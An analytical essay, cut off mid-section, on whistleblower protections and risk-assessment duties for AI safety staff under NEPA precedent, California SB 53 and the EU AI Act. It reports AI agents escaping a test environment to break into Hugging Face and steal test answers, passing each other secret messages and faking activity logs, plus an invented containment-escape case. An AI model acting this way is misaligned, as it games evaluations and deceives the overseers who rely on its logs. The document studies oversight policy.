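# How legal duties to assess AI risks could give internal safety staff leverage from outside the company

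## Why internal safety staff may need leverage from outside the company

Companies that build advanced AI models employ staff to test the models before release, estimate what could go wrong, and check that the company keeps its published safety commitments. These internal safety staff work for managers who must also consider revenue and release dates. If the staff advise a delay, the managers can consider the advice, reject it and release the model anyway, which makes the advice an overruled finding. Often nobody outside the company learns of the finding.

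Lawmakers have begun to require some of this testing and writing. An assessment duty is a legal duty to examine and document the risks of a system before or while people use it. California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act both impose a version of this duty on developers of the most capable models. On its own, such a duty governs the document but not the decision to release, so a company can accurately describe a serious risk, file the description and release on the planned day without breaking the law's assessment requirement. The employees who write the assessment also have a reason to describe the risks mildly, because the people who want the release decide their promotions.

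In *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the law professor Selbst doubted that such a duty would change much inside most companies. He argued that firms that cared only about compliance would bend the assessments to their commercial aims, and that only firms with some wider sense of obligation would redesign anything. He was more hopeful that regulators and the public could learn how an industry works from the assessment documents, even if the company that produced the documents changed nothing, but this requires someone outside the company to get them.

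Outside readers may also give safety staff outside leverage, which is the influence staff gain inside a company because someone outside it can learn of their finding and act on it. Staff do not have to contact anyone themselves. It can be enough that managers know the finding may come out and who would then question them about it.

### What made environmental assessments count

The best-studied precedent is the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), enacted in 1970. It requires a federal agency that plans a project with significant environmental effects to publish an impact statement covering those effects, the alternatives, and the harms the agency cannot avoid, but it does not forbid harmful projects.

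The act's early results were poor. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, by Bamberger and Mulligan, recounts that the drafters seem to have assumed agencies would comply. The text gave nobody the job of checking, and many agencies resisted. In 1973 the law professor Joseph Sax predicted that such laws would yield little except "fodder for law review writers" and work for consultants. On Bamberger and Mulligan's account, the act became more effective because of oversight that its text had not provided for. An executive order strengthened the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, which issued increasingly detailed instructions to agencies. Courts heard challenges to impact statements and halted projects with injunctions, which caused agencies delays, expense and bad publicity.

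Serge Taylor studied two of the agencies, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service, in *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984). He argued that analysts inside the agencies gained influence because outside groups and courts could use their documents. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025) gives the example of an agency full of civil engineers who build dams. Once the agency has to study how a dam affects fish, it must hire fisheries scientists, who probably care about fish. The agency then publishes what they found. Environmental groups read the statement and sue if it skips something important, and a judge may stop the work until the agency does the study properly. After a few such cases, a project manager has a practical reason to listen to the fisheries scientist's objections before anyone sues. Bamberger and Mulligan report Taylor's finding that an environmental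 unit's effectiveness depended partly on outside support, along with its own commitment, its autonomy and the clarity of its goals.

The same pressure also led agencies to design projects to stay below the threshold that triggers a full impact statement, as the legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen noted in work that Legal Planet summarises. Most federal actions never go through one. Agencies sometimes stay below the threshold by reducing the environmental damage, which is good, but they may also drop useful work, such as managing forests to reduce fire risk, because the paperwork would be heavy. NEPA is also a less stable model than it used to be. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Lack Of Coordination Threatens Environmental Policy* (2025), it had changed more in the preceding year than perhaps at any other time in its history.

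In 2008, Bamberger and Mulligan studied a requirement derived from NEPA. Since 2002, it has obliged US agencies to write a privacy impact assessment before they buy or develop a computer system that holds personal information. They compared how two departments handled the same technology, a chip that can be scanned by radio from a distance.

The State Department wanted to put a radio chip in US passports. Its published assessment was about a page and a half long and did not mention the radio technology. Department staff had been discussing "skimming", in which a stranger reads the chip without the owner's knowledge, since January 2003. The public learned this from documents the department later released under freedom of information law. The department did not order tests of the weakness until February 2005, months after it had completed the assessment. It eventually added protections amid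 outside criticism, and the rollout slipped by a year.

The Department of Homeland Security wanted to put similar chips in the forms that foreign visitors carry. It published assessments of 8 and 33 pages, with charts of the threats and proposed remedies, and it changed the design after privacy groups and outside experts commented. The difference between the departments extended beyond these two programmes. In Senate testimony, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, reported that most State Department assessments were one or two pages long, compared with 25 to 35 pages at Homeland Security (CDT, 2008).

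Both departments worked under the same statute, and neither faced much supervision from the White House, Congress or the courts. One difference that Bamberger and Mulligan stress is that Homeland Security had a privacy officer, a post created by Congress, who could take concerns outside the department. The first officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, reported directly to the secretary and claimed the right to report to Congress without edits from her department or the White House. She used that channel as a threat and to invite closer scrutiny from outsiders. She then persuaded the secretary to set up a committee of outside experts, to whom programme managers had to explain their choices. Bamberger and Mulligan connect this to the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, which suggests that people start to anticipate objections when they must justify themselves to an audience whose views they do not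 know.

This evidence is only suggestive, since it covers two programmes and Bamberger and Mulligan call their analysis preliminary. Page counts alone are weak evidence, although it is hard to defend an assessment of a radio chip that doesn't discuss the chip. Although Kelly had a supportive boss, the paper lists Homeland Security as a whole among the departments that lagged in completing their assessments. After she left, the post stood empty for ten months. Her successor asserted the office's authority less, and a new secretary moved policy work elsewhere. The leverage had depended heavily on two people, which is why Bamberger and Mulligan wanted Congress to write the reporting line into statute.

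Independence also has drawbacks. Shapiro (2017), in *Structure and Process*, interviewed 16 practitioners of cost-benefit analysis and 16 of environmental assessment, and found that where an agency places its analysts affects their analysis. Analysts at a distance from the programme can challenge it more easily. But Bamberger and Mulligan point out that independence makes it harder to include the same people in the teams that make the early design choices.

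Another gap in the precedent matters a good deal for AI. When a privacy group asked for draft assessments of an airline passenger screening system, a federal court refused because the drafts were "predecisional", meaning that they came before the agency's decision. The public gets only the final text, which may no longer include an analyst's objection.

A private AI company may already employ safety specialists, but they have very little of the outside leverage in this arrangement. NEPA binds federal agencies and affects a company only when it needs federal money or approval. The Administrative Procedure Act, which EPIC's *Administrative Procedure Act (APA) Comments* describes as governing how agencies operate and deal with the public, also applies to government, as does the freedom of information law that forms part of it. A journalist cannot use that law to demand an AI company's test report.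 Outsiders also have no established way to ask a court to halt a model release because the risk assessment was inadequate, and the company's head of safety has nothing like Kelly's reporting line to Congress.

### The 2024 dispute over what AI staff may say

Without those channels, a finding reaches people outside the company only if an employee discloses it. In 2024, staff at the leading companies publicly explained why that was hard.

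In May 2024, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. A forum post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, dates the practice to at least 2017. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, declined to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

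OpenAI retreated quickly. In a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that on 23 May the company told former employees it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the ban on criticism.

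Even without a non-disparagement clause, which stops a person from criticising the company, a confidentiality agreement stops them from revealing what they learned there, and a safety finding consists almost entirely of such information. On 4 June, twelve days after OpenAI's message, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

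The letter listed the kinds of information that companies have and outsiders lack: what the systems can and cannot do, how well the protective measures work, and how likely various harms are. It did not disclose any particular finding. The signatories wrote that companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. They said broad confidentiality agreements meant that staff could raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Whistleblower law was not enough, they argued, because it "focus[es] on illegal activity", and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

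Many whistleblower laws protect employees only if they report a violation. An employee who believes a model is dangerous has no violation to report if the company broke no rule by building it. Sayidali and colleagues describe the US position in August 2026 similarly. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger", but only from government employees. Protection for private-sector workers generally covers listed kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only reports of legal violations.

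Even when employees have good formal protection, it can be hard to prove that they were dismissed for raising concerns. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections had nothing to do with it and accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is enough to keep other employees quiet.

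The letter asked companies for four voluntary commitments, including an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent body. The signatories did not claim a general right to leak, and accepted in return that staff should use this process, once it existed, before going public.

### Four designs

Four kinds of legal rule could let someone outside the company learn that it overruled a safety finding, even if no employee is willing to risk their career by speaking publicly.

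A law could require a company to keep dissent records, which are written, dated accounts of a staff member's disagreement and management's answer. The company would have to give these records to a regulator on request, much as the EU AI Act already lets a regulator demand certain documents from model developers. This design keeps trade secrets fairly safe, but it only works if an official asks for the records and understands them.

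A rule could go further and require the company or a public body to publish overruled findings with the reasons for rejecting them, so that competitors, customers, journalists and legislators could react. This option is closest to the NEPA model, and it fixes that model's flaw by revealing the disagreement as well as the final text. It also carries the largest risk of disclosing too much, since a full account of how an AI model escaped its controls could help someone repeat the escape.

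Lawsuits offer a third path, which needs no new disclosure statute. During discovery, each side can compel the other to hand over relevant documents, and an old internal warning can become evidence that the company knew of the risk. Privilege limits this by letting a party withhold certain documents, particularly legal advice. Lawsuits also usually come only after someone has been harmed, so their effect on a release decision depends on whether managers think about a future trial while they can still delay the release.

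Anonymous reporting to authorities still relies on an employee deciding to report, but the employee doesn't have to give a name. SB 53 comes close to this by requiring large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, although the reports go to the company itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, counts whistleblower protections among the main tools for learning more than developers choose to disclose. Anonymity can offer little protection in practice, because if three people ran an evaluation and its results reach a regulator, the company has few people to suspect.

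### A test example and five questions

An invented case makes the designs easier to compare. An evaluation lead at an AI company runs a new model through 50 trials in a sealed test environment, and in 4 of them the model reaches systems outside that environment. She reports this and advises delaying the release until engineers understand the cause. Management reads her report and releases the model on schedule. Nobody has been hurt, and no law plainly forbids the release.

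The example is more realistic than it would have been a few years ago. In 2026 an OpenAI model undergoing cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body.

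The managers in the example may be acting in good faith. Four escapes in 50 runs is a rate of 8 percent, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 19 percent. The managers might also believe, perhaps correctly, that the test environment was badly configured or that the released product will run under tighter controls. Outside leverage means that someone without a stake in the release date can ask for their reasons, although it does not settle who is right.

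Five questions bring out what a given law would do for the evaluation lead:

1. Who learns of the finding?
2. Does that happen before release?
3. What can the recipient do?
4. What protects the author?
5. How might the company change what it writes down?

The second and third questions belong together because a regulator can impose the delay that the evaluation lead advised only if it hears of the escapes in time and has power over releases. If it hears a year later, it can perhaps fine the company. If it hears in time but lacks that power, it can only ask the company to wait. The fourth question covers dismissal and lost equity, as well as subtler penalties that are hard to prove, such as a transfer to duller work.

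The fifth is the easiest to forget when drafting a law. Agencies under NEPA redesigned projects to avoid the full impact statement, and a company that knows outsiders may read its safety reports can similarly change how it writes them. It can ask the evaluation lead to give her advice by telephone, or to send it through a lawyer so that privilege covers it. It can also edit the reports, so that "The model reached outside systems in 4 of 50 runs" might become "some containment anomalies observed; follow-up planned". A regulator who demanded the file would then see no reason to ask anything further.

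## California's SB 53: protected reports and an anonymous channel inside the company

California's SB 53 requires the AI companies it covers to publish safety documents, and it protects employees who report that a document is false or that the company is creating serious danger. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The publication duties are in the state's Business and Professions Code, and the staff protections are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code.

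The publication duties matter to staff because they make some company promises legally binding. A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses catastrophic risk, responds to the results and considers them in release decisions. The statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also requires the company to comply with its own framework. An employee who sees the company break that framework therefore has a breach of state law to report, which the signatories of the 2024 open letter mostly did not have.

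### Who may report, and what

Section 1107 defines a covered employee as one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) if the theft causes injury or property loss, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

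It is unclear how many people this covers. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, describes a broad reading that includes everyone who works on information security, since they help keep the model weights from being stolen. A narrow reading includes only the safety team, or only the part of it that deals with catastrophic risks. A court may eventually have to choose between these readings. The evaluation lead in the test example probably qualifies under either one.

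Section 1107.1 protects a covered employee who reports a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. The company doesn't have to have broken any law. The danger must come from one of three things that a model might do:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
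- evade the control of its developer or user

The risk must also be large enough that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the company's share price does not count as property damage.

The employee may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The company may not punish the employee for a protected report or use a contract or policy to prevent one, so a confidentiality agreement can't lawfully block a protected report to the Attorney General. The company must also notify covered employees of these rights. The section does not protect disclosures to journalists or the public, even when the danger is imminent.

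The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows such a danger. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) objects that whistleblowers would have to show a foreseeable and material risk, which is more than a good-faith concern. That slightly overstates the burden, because an employee whose reasonable belief turns out to be wrong is still protected. But the employee does need grounds for thinking the harm could reach the required scale, and those are hard to find for a kind of accident that has never happened.

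Employees who report a breach of law have an easier task. An older provision, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers every employee in every industry. According to the summary printed with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), it protects those who have reasonable cause to believe that their information discloses a violation. SB 53 leaves this provision in place and creates new violations that any employee, even a software engineer with no safety duties, could report under it. LawAI's examples include a misleading public statement about risk and a failure to report an incident or follow the published framework.

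| | Warning of a catastrophic risk | Report of a breach of law |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Covered employees | Any employee |
| What they must reasonably believe | The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | The company has broken a law, which includes SB 53's duty to follow its own framework |
| Scale of possible harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | No minimum |
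| Outside recipients | The Attorney General or a federal authority | Any government or law enforcement agency |

### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports about catastrophic risks or breaches of SB 53. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

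This could help staff whose immediate managers have overruled them. A director who might never have heard of the evaluation lead's advice now receives it, along with management's answer, and lawyers may later request the same papers in a lawsuit. However, a report filed just after one quarterly update may not reach the board for almost three months, and the model could be on sale for most of that time.

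The rule for accused executives is also limited. If a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the company has no duty to share it with that person, but the law doesn't expressly forbid sharing it. A report that only describes a release as unsafe may not allege wrongdoing, in which case the officer who approved the release would receive it as usual.

LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly bar companies from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. It also found that an employee needs only "good faith" to use the channel, but "reasonable cause" to be protected against retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly, be identified, and have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company dismissed them.

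### If the company retaliates

If the company dismisses the evaluation lead after she goes to the Attorney General, she must first show, on the balance of probabilities, that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This makes her case easier to prove, because she doesn't have to disprove every other explanation the company offers.

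A covered employee who sues can also ask the court for an order before the case ends. According to the codified text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), the court must grant appropriate relief if she shows reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The court must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct. If she wins, the court may order the company to pay her legal fees.

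Luskin criticizes the section for not specifying back pay, compensation or punitive damages, which are familiar from other whistleblower laws. LawAI thinks a successful employee could recover damages, and section 1107.1 preserves remedies available under other laws. But an employee considering a report may have to pay for a lawsuit to find out whether damages are available.

### What the state receives without a whistleblower

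Even if no employee reports anything, a large frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part, but it need not mention that an employee disagreed. The company may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of redaction it made and why, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

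Two other kinds of document go to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state agency that prepares for disasters. Large developers send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. An incident report needs to include only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

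Section 22757.13(f) exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and covered employees' reports from the California Public Records Act, so the public cannot demand them from the state. The legislature's stated reason is that they may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The Attorney General and OES may pass incident reports and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, so others in government can learn of a finding without it becoming public.

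From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must also produce an annual report on disclosures by covered employees, and OES must produce one on safety incidents. The offices must publish these reports or at least send them to lawmakers, but the reports will contain only anonymised and combined information. A legislator might learn how many employees raised concerns, but probably not that a particular company released a model against its evaluation lead's advice.

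### The Hugging Face intrusion and the reporting threshold

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave the reporting rules a prominent test within seven months. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI staff had turned off some of the usual safeguards for an evaluation, and agents built on two of the company's models broke into Hugging Face to find the test answers. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

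California did not require OpenAI to report the attack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, said it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later added that SB 53 was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

Arnold and Llerena's analysis, published before the hearing, shows how the state could reach that answer. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm, such as an injury. The attack caused no physical harm and little financial loss. The fourth covers a model that uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

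The agents were under evaluation, but OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking skill, so this exclusion arguably didn't apply. It was less clear in July whether they had deceived OpenAI. By the end of August there was more evidence, because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found that agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Snow had given his answer about two weeks before METR's report came out. The hardest requirement to meet is still the increase in catastrophic risk, because stealing test answers is far from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. The state's conclusion is therefore defensible under the law's text, but that text leaves regulators without a report on the kind of event they might want to study before anyone gets hurt.

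The threshold also affects staff, because an employee can't report a company's silence about an incident as a breach of SB 53 if the company had no duty to report it. Before the August hearing, an OpenAI employee might reasonably have believed that the duty applied. That belief would be harder to hold about a similar attack now that the state has publicly taken the opposite view.

Employees might have filled important gaps in the investigation of this case. Mission Local reported that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, but the outside investigators the company let in covered only 18 days in June and July. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. The investigation therefore did not cover what staff noticed in May or whom they told.

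Arnold and Llerena propose requiring reports of model theft and loss of control even when no harm results, and giving agencies power to demand details. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposed that developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Those proposals concern monitoring and security rather than staff reports.

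### Complaints and enforcement up to December 2026

The closest thing to a public complaint that a company broke its own safety framework came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In February 2026, it alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework called for protections against models "going rogue" once they reached a high level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI disputed the claim. An outside group can make this argument only by comparing published documents, whereas an employee may know what the company actually did.

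It is also uncertain which companies the law binds. In late January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. At the August hearing, committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI, but mainly under older laws. He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, then issued a subpoena, announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and filed suit on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped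 and were misusing other organisations' resources.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the dispute yet.

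His office also encouraged anyone with relevant information to come forward, saying that the full scope of the problem was unknown because OpenAI had not answered the office's detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). An OpenAI employee who did so could rely on the older whistleblower provision without having to show a catastrophic risk, if they reasonably believed that their information disclosed a violation of any law, including the unfair competition law.

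Neither news report on the suit mentions an employee's claim under section 1107.1. That is weak evidence about how often staff have used the new protections, because staff reports are confidential and the Attorney General's first annual count is not due until 2027.

### The main criticisms

The law's threshold counts serious injuries as well as deaths, though critics often describe it as a 50-death threshold. LawAI notes that New York's general whistleblower law can cover a danger to a single person. It also objects to the requirement that all the harm come from one incident, which could exclude a model that contributes to hundreds of deaths in different places over several months. The definition also excludes a cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out, however large. The best reply is that the threshold applies only to warnings about lawful conduct, which California's older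 law did not protect at all. Employees who report a breach need not estimate casualties, but this helps only if the company has made a promise that it can break.

The exclusion of contractors is harder to defend. AI companies often hire them to find weaknesses in models by attacking them and to run safety evaluations, so a contractor may be the person who finds the problem. Luskin points out that the law also leaves out consultants and external auditors. LawAI sees some advantage in protecting a narrow group, because people who work on serious risks should make better-informed reports. That justifies a limit based on expertise, but a contractor who runs evaluations has the same expertise as an employee who does. LawAI also thinks a full-time contractor on a long contract might persuade a court that they were really an employee.

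Another complaint is that the penalties are too small. A large developer that publishes a false statement or breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. Retaliation against a whistleblower carries a state penalty of up to $10,000. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, these maximums are 0.2 percent and 0.002 percent of that revenue. The researcher who refused OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024 had put nearly 200 times the maximum retaliation penalty at risk. An employee's lawsuit could cost the company much more than the penalty, particularly if it includes lost equity, but that deterrent depends on the employee's willingness to sue.

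Some of the law's limits came late in the legislative process. An earlier version would have required annual audits by outside firms, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but the final law does not. The Assembly amended the bill again on 5 September 2025, just over three weeks before Newsom signed it. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, according to an Assembly analysis from September 2025. But the Legislature's floor analysis shows that the amendments also included the duty to publish safety frameworks, which gives ordinary employees something to report.

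Perhaps the most serious problem for outside leverage is that government agencies may lack the power to act on a report. LawAI found that OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. Supporters can answer that the law's main purpose is to collect evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the claims and lawmakers use what they learn. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the paper, has since joined OES, which may help provide the technical expertise that LawAI thought the agencies needed. Bonta's lawsuit also shows that an Attorney General can find other legal grounds to act, but he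 used them four months after an attack on another company, and an employee who advises a delay needs someone to act within days or weeks.

### How New York treats staff

New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar incident-reporting duty on frontier developers, but staff there can rely on a general whistleblower law that is broader than California's. LawAI says this law covers contractors and protects warnings of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the company has broken no law. An evaluation lead in New York could therefore warn an authority about the escapes without arguing that they might hurt more than 50 people. She would have more trouble showing that the company had breached the RAISE Act itself. Arnold and Llerena found that the act defines a critical safety incident exactly as SB 53 does, so a company that did not report something like the Hugging Face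 attack would arguably comply in New York too.

### The test example under SB 53

Suppose the evaluation lead works in California for a large frontier developer whose framework commits it only to "review containment results before release". Management reviewed the 4 escapes she recorded in 50 runs and then went ahead with the release, so it kept that commitment.

The company doesn't have to file an incident report, because nobody was hurt and an escape on its own doesn't count as deception. If her trials were part of a catastrophic-risk assessment, the company must summarise the results in its transparency report. But the public may not see that summary until release day, and the company can leave out her advice to delay. If the company also uses the model internally, OES might receive a confidential summary some weeks later.

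She could go to the Attorney General before release. Evading the developer's control is one of the listed dangers, so she has part of a case. She would still need reasonable grounds to believe that the risk could reach catastrophic scale, and four escapes that harmed nobody may not be enough. Her case would be stronger if she could show what the model reached and what it could do there. Even then, SB 53 gives the Attorney General no express power to delay the release. She needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but she has already signed a report to management that makes the same argument, so her colleagues and managers could easily guess who wrote the second one.

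Her position would improve if the company published something misleading. Suppose the transparency report described the escapes as "minor anomalies" and claimed the containment measures had worked. If that gave a materially false picture, any employee who knew about the 4 escapes could report a breach. The company could defend itself by showing that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable under the circumstances.

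If the framework instead promised not to release any model that has escaped a sealed environment until engineers have explained the cause, the company would violate both the framework and SB 53 by releasing on schedule. The evaluation lead would no longer have to predict a catastrophe. She, or a colleague with no safety role who knows the facts, could give the Attorney General the framework, her report and the release date. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

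This also gives her a much stronger argument inside the company. Before the release, she can tell management that its plan is illegal, which is more likely to get the attention of the company's lawyers than another request for caution. But the protection for reports outside the company is less certain at that stage. Section 1107.1 refers to a developer that "has violated" the law, and a company that only plans to break its framework may not have violated anything yet. She might have to wait until the release to be sure she is protected, and by then it would be too late to get the delay she wanted.

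The company can also change its promise, because SB 53 lets it modify its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. As written, the law would let management drop the commitment, release the model the next day and publish its reasons weeks later. The company would at least have to defend the change in public, and the timing would look bad. A more careful company would never make so specific a promise. If the framework says only that engineers will investigate escapes "as appropriate", the evaluation lead would again have to argue about catastrophic risk.

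## The EU AI Act: document demands and a whistleblower inbox at the regulator

The European Union's regulator can keep a model off the market in some circumstances, whereas California's Attorney General can receive a warning from safety staff but has no express power to delay a release. The EU regulator can also demand a company's documents and test its models. It could learn of a safety finding that the company overruled by requesting the relevant documents, or from someone at the company who sends the finding to the regulator's anonymous inbox.

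The regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive body. It supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced models, which it calls models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties in Article 55: developers must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. Because developers must mitigate risks as well as assess them, describing a serious risk accurately is not enough.

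### Whether a request could reach internal dissent

Most developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, this documentation includes the testing process and the evaluation results. The Commission may also request "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance", according to the official text on its *Article 91* page.

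Articles 91 to 93, which contain the Commission's main powers over these models, do not mention disagreement among staff or overruled advice. Whether the Commission could request a record of dissent therefore depends on whether that record is "necessary" for assessing compliance. The stronger argument is probably that it is, because a memo advising delay, together with management's answer, is good evidence of whether the company assessed the risk properly and did enough about it. A company could argue that compliance depends on the precautions it took, not on who disagreed with them. Courts have had little chance to settle the point, since the Commission could not use these powers until August 2026.

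A request must specify what information the Commission wants, so an official who doesn't know that a memo exists has to guess, or ask broadly for every written recommendation against release. Article 91 covers "information" as well as documents, so the official could also ask whether anyone on the safety staff advised a delay. The Commission can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. That is well over ten times SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation.

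But the Act doesn't require anyone to record dissent, whereas European data protection guidance asks companies to write down why they overrode their data protection officer. If the evaluation lead gave her advice by phone, the company could hand over every document it has without revealing that advice.

### What the Commission can do with a finding

If documents are not enough, the AI Office can test the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the office may do this to check compliance or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Before it asks for access, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about internal testing and safeguards, which gives officials another chance to ask what the safety staff thought.

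The European Commission set out the procedure in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which it adopted in July 2026. Officials may demand the same access to a model that employees have, including access to its weights. They may also make the company switch off logs that would record their tests. In a dispute about escapes from a test environment, the AI Office could therefore repeat the trials and learn more than it would by arguing over the wording of a memo.

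The Commission can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, and it can make a company's own offer to reduce a risk legally binding. The July regulation adds emergency orders, which can keep a model off the market before the Commission opens formal proceedings. To issue one, the Commission must find an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and must also find, on an initial view of the evidence, that the company has broken the Act. Article 93 itself doesn't include emergency orders, so a company that missed a launch date because of one might well challenge it in court.

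The public would probably learn little of this. Article 78 sets the Act's confidentiality rules, and the European Commission's *Recital 167* page explains that authorities should protect trade secrets, confidential business information and public security, among other interests. The July regulation also applies Article 78 to the outside experts the Commission hires. In formal proceedings, the Commission can disclose material that a company calls confidential if an overriding interest justifies it, but it must first give the company a week to object. Regulators see the finding but journalists and competitors don't, so any pressure on management has to come from officials.

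### What the Code of Practice makes companies explain

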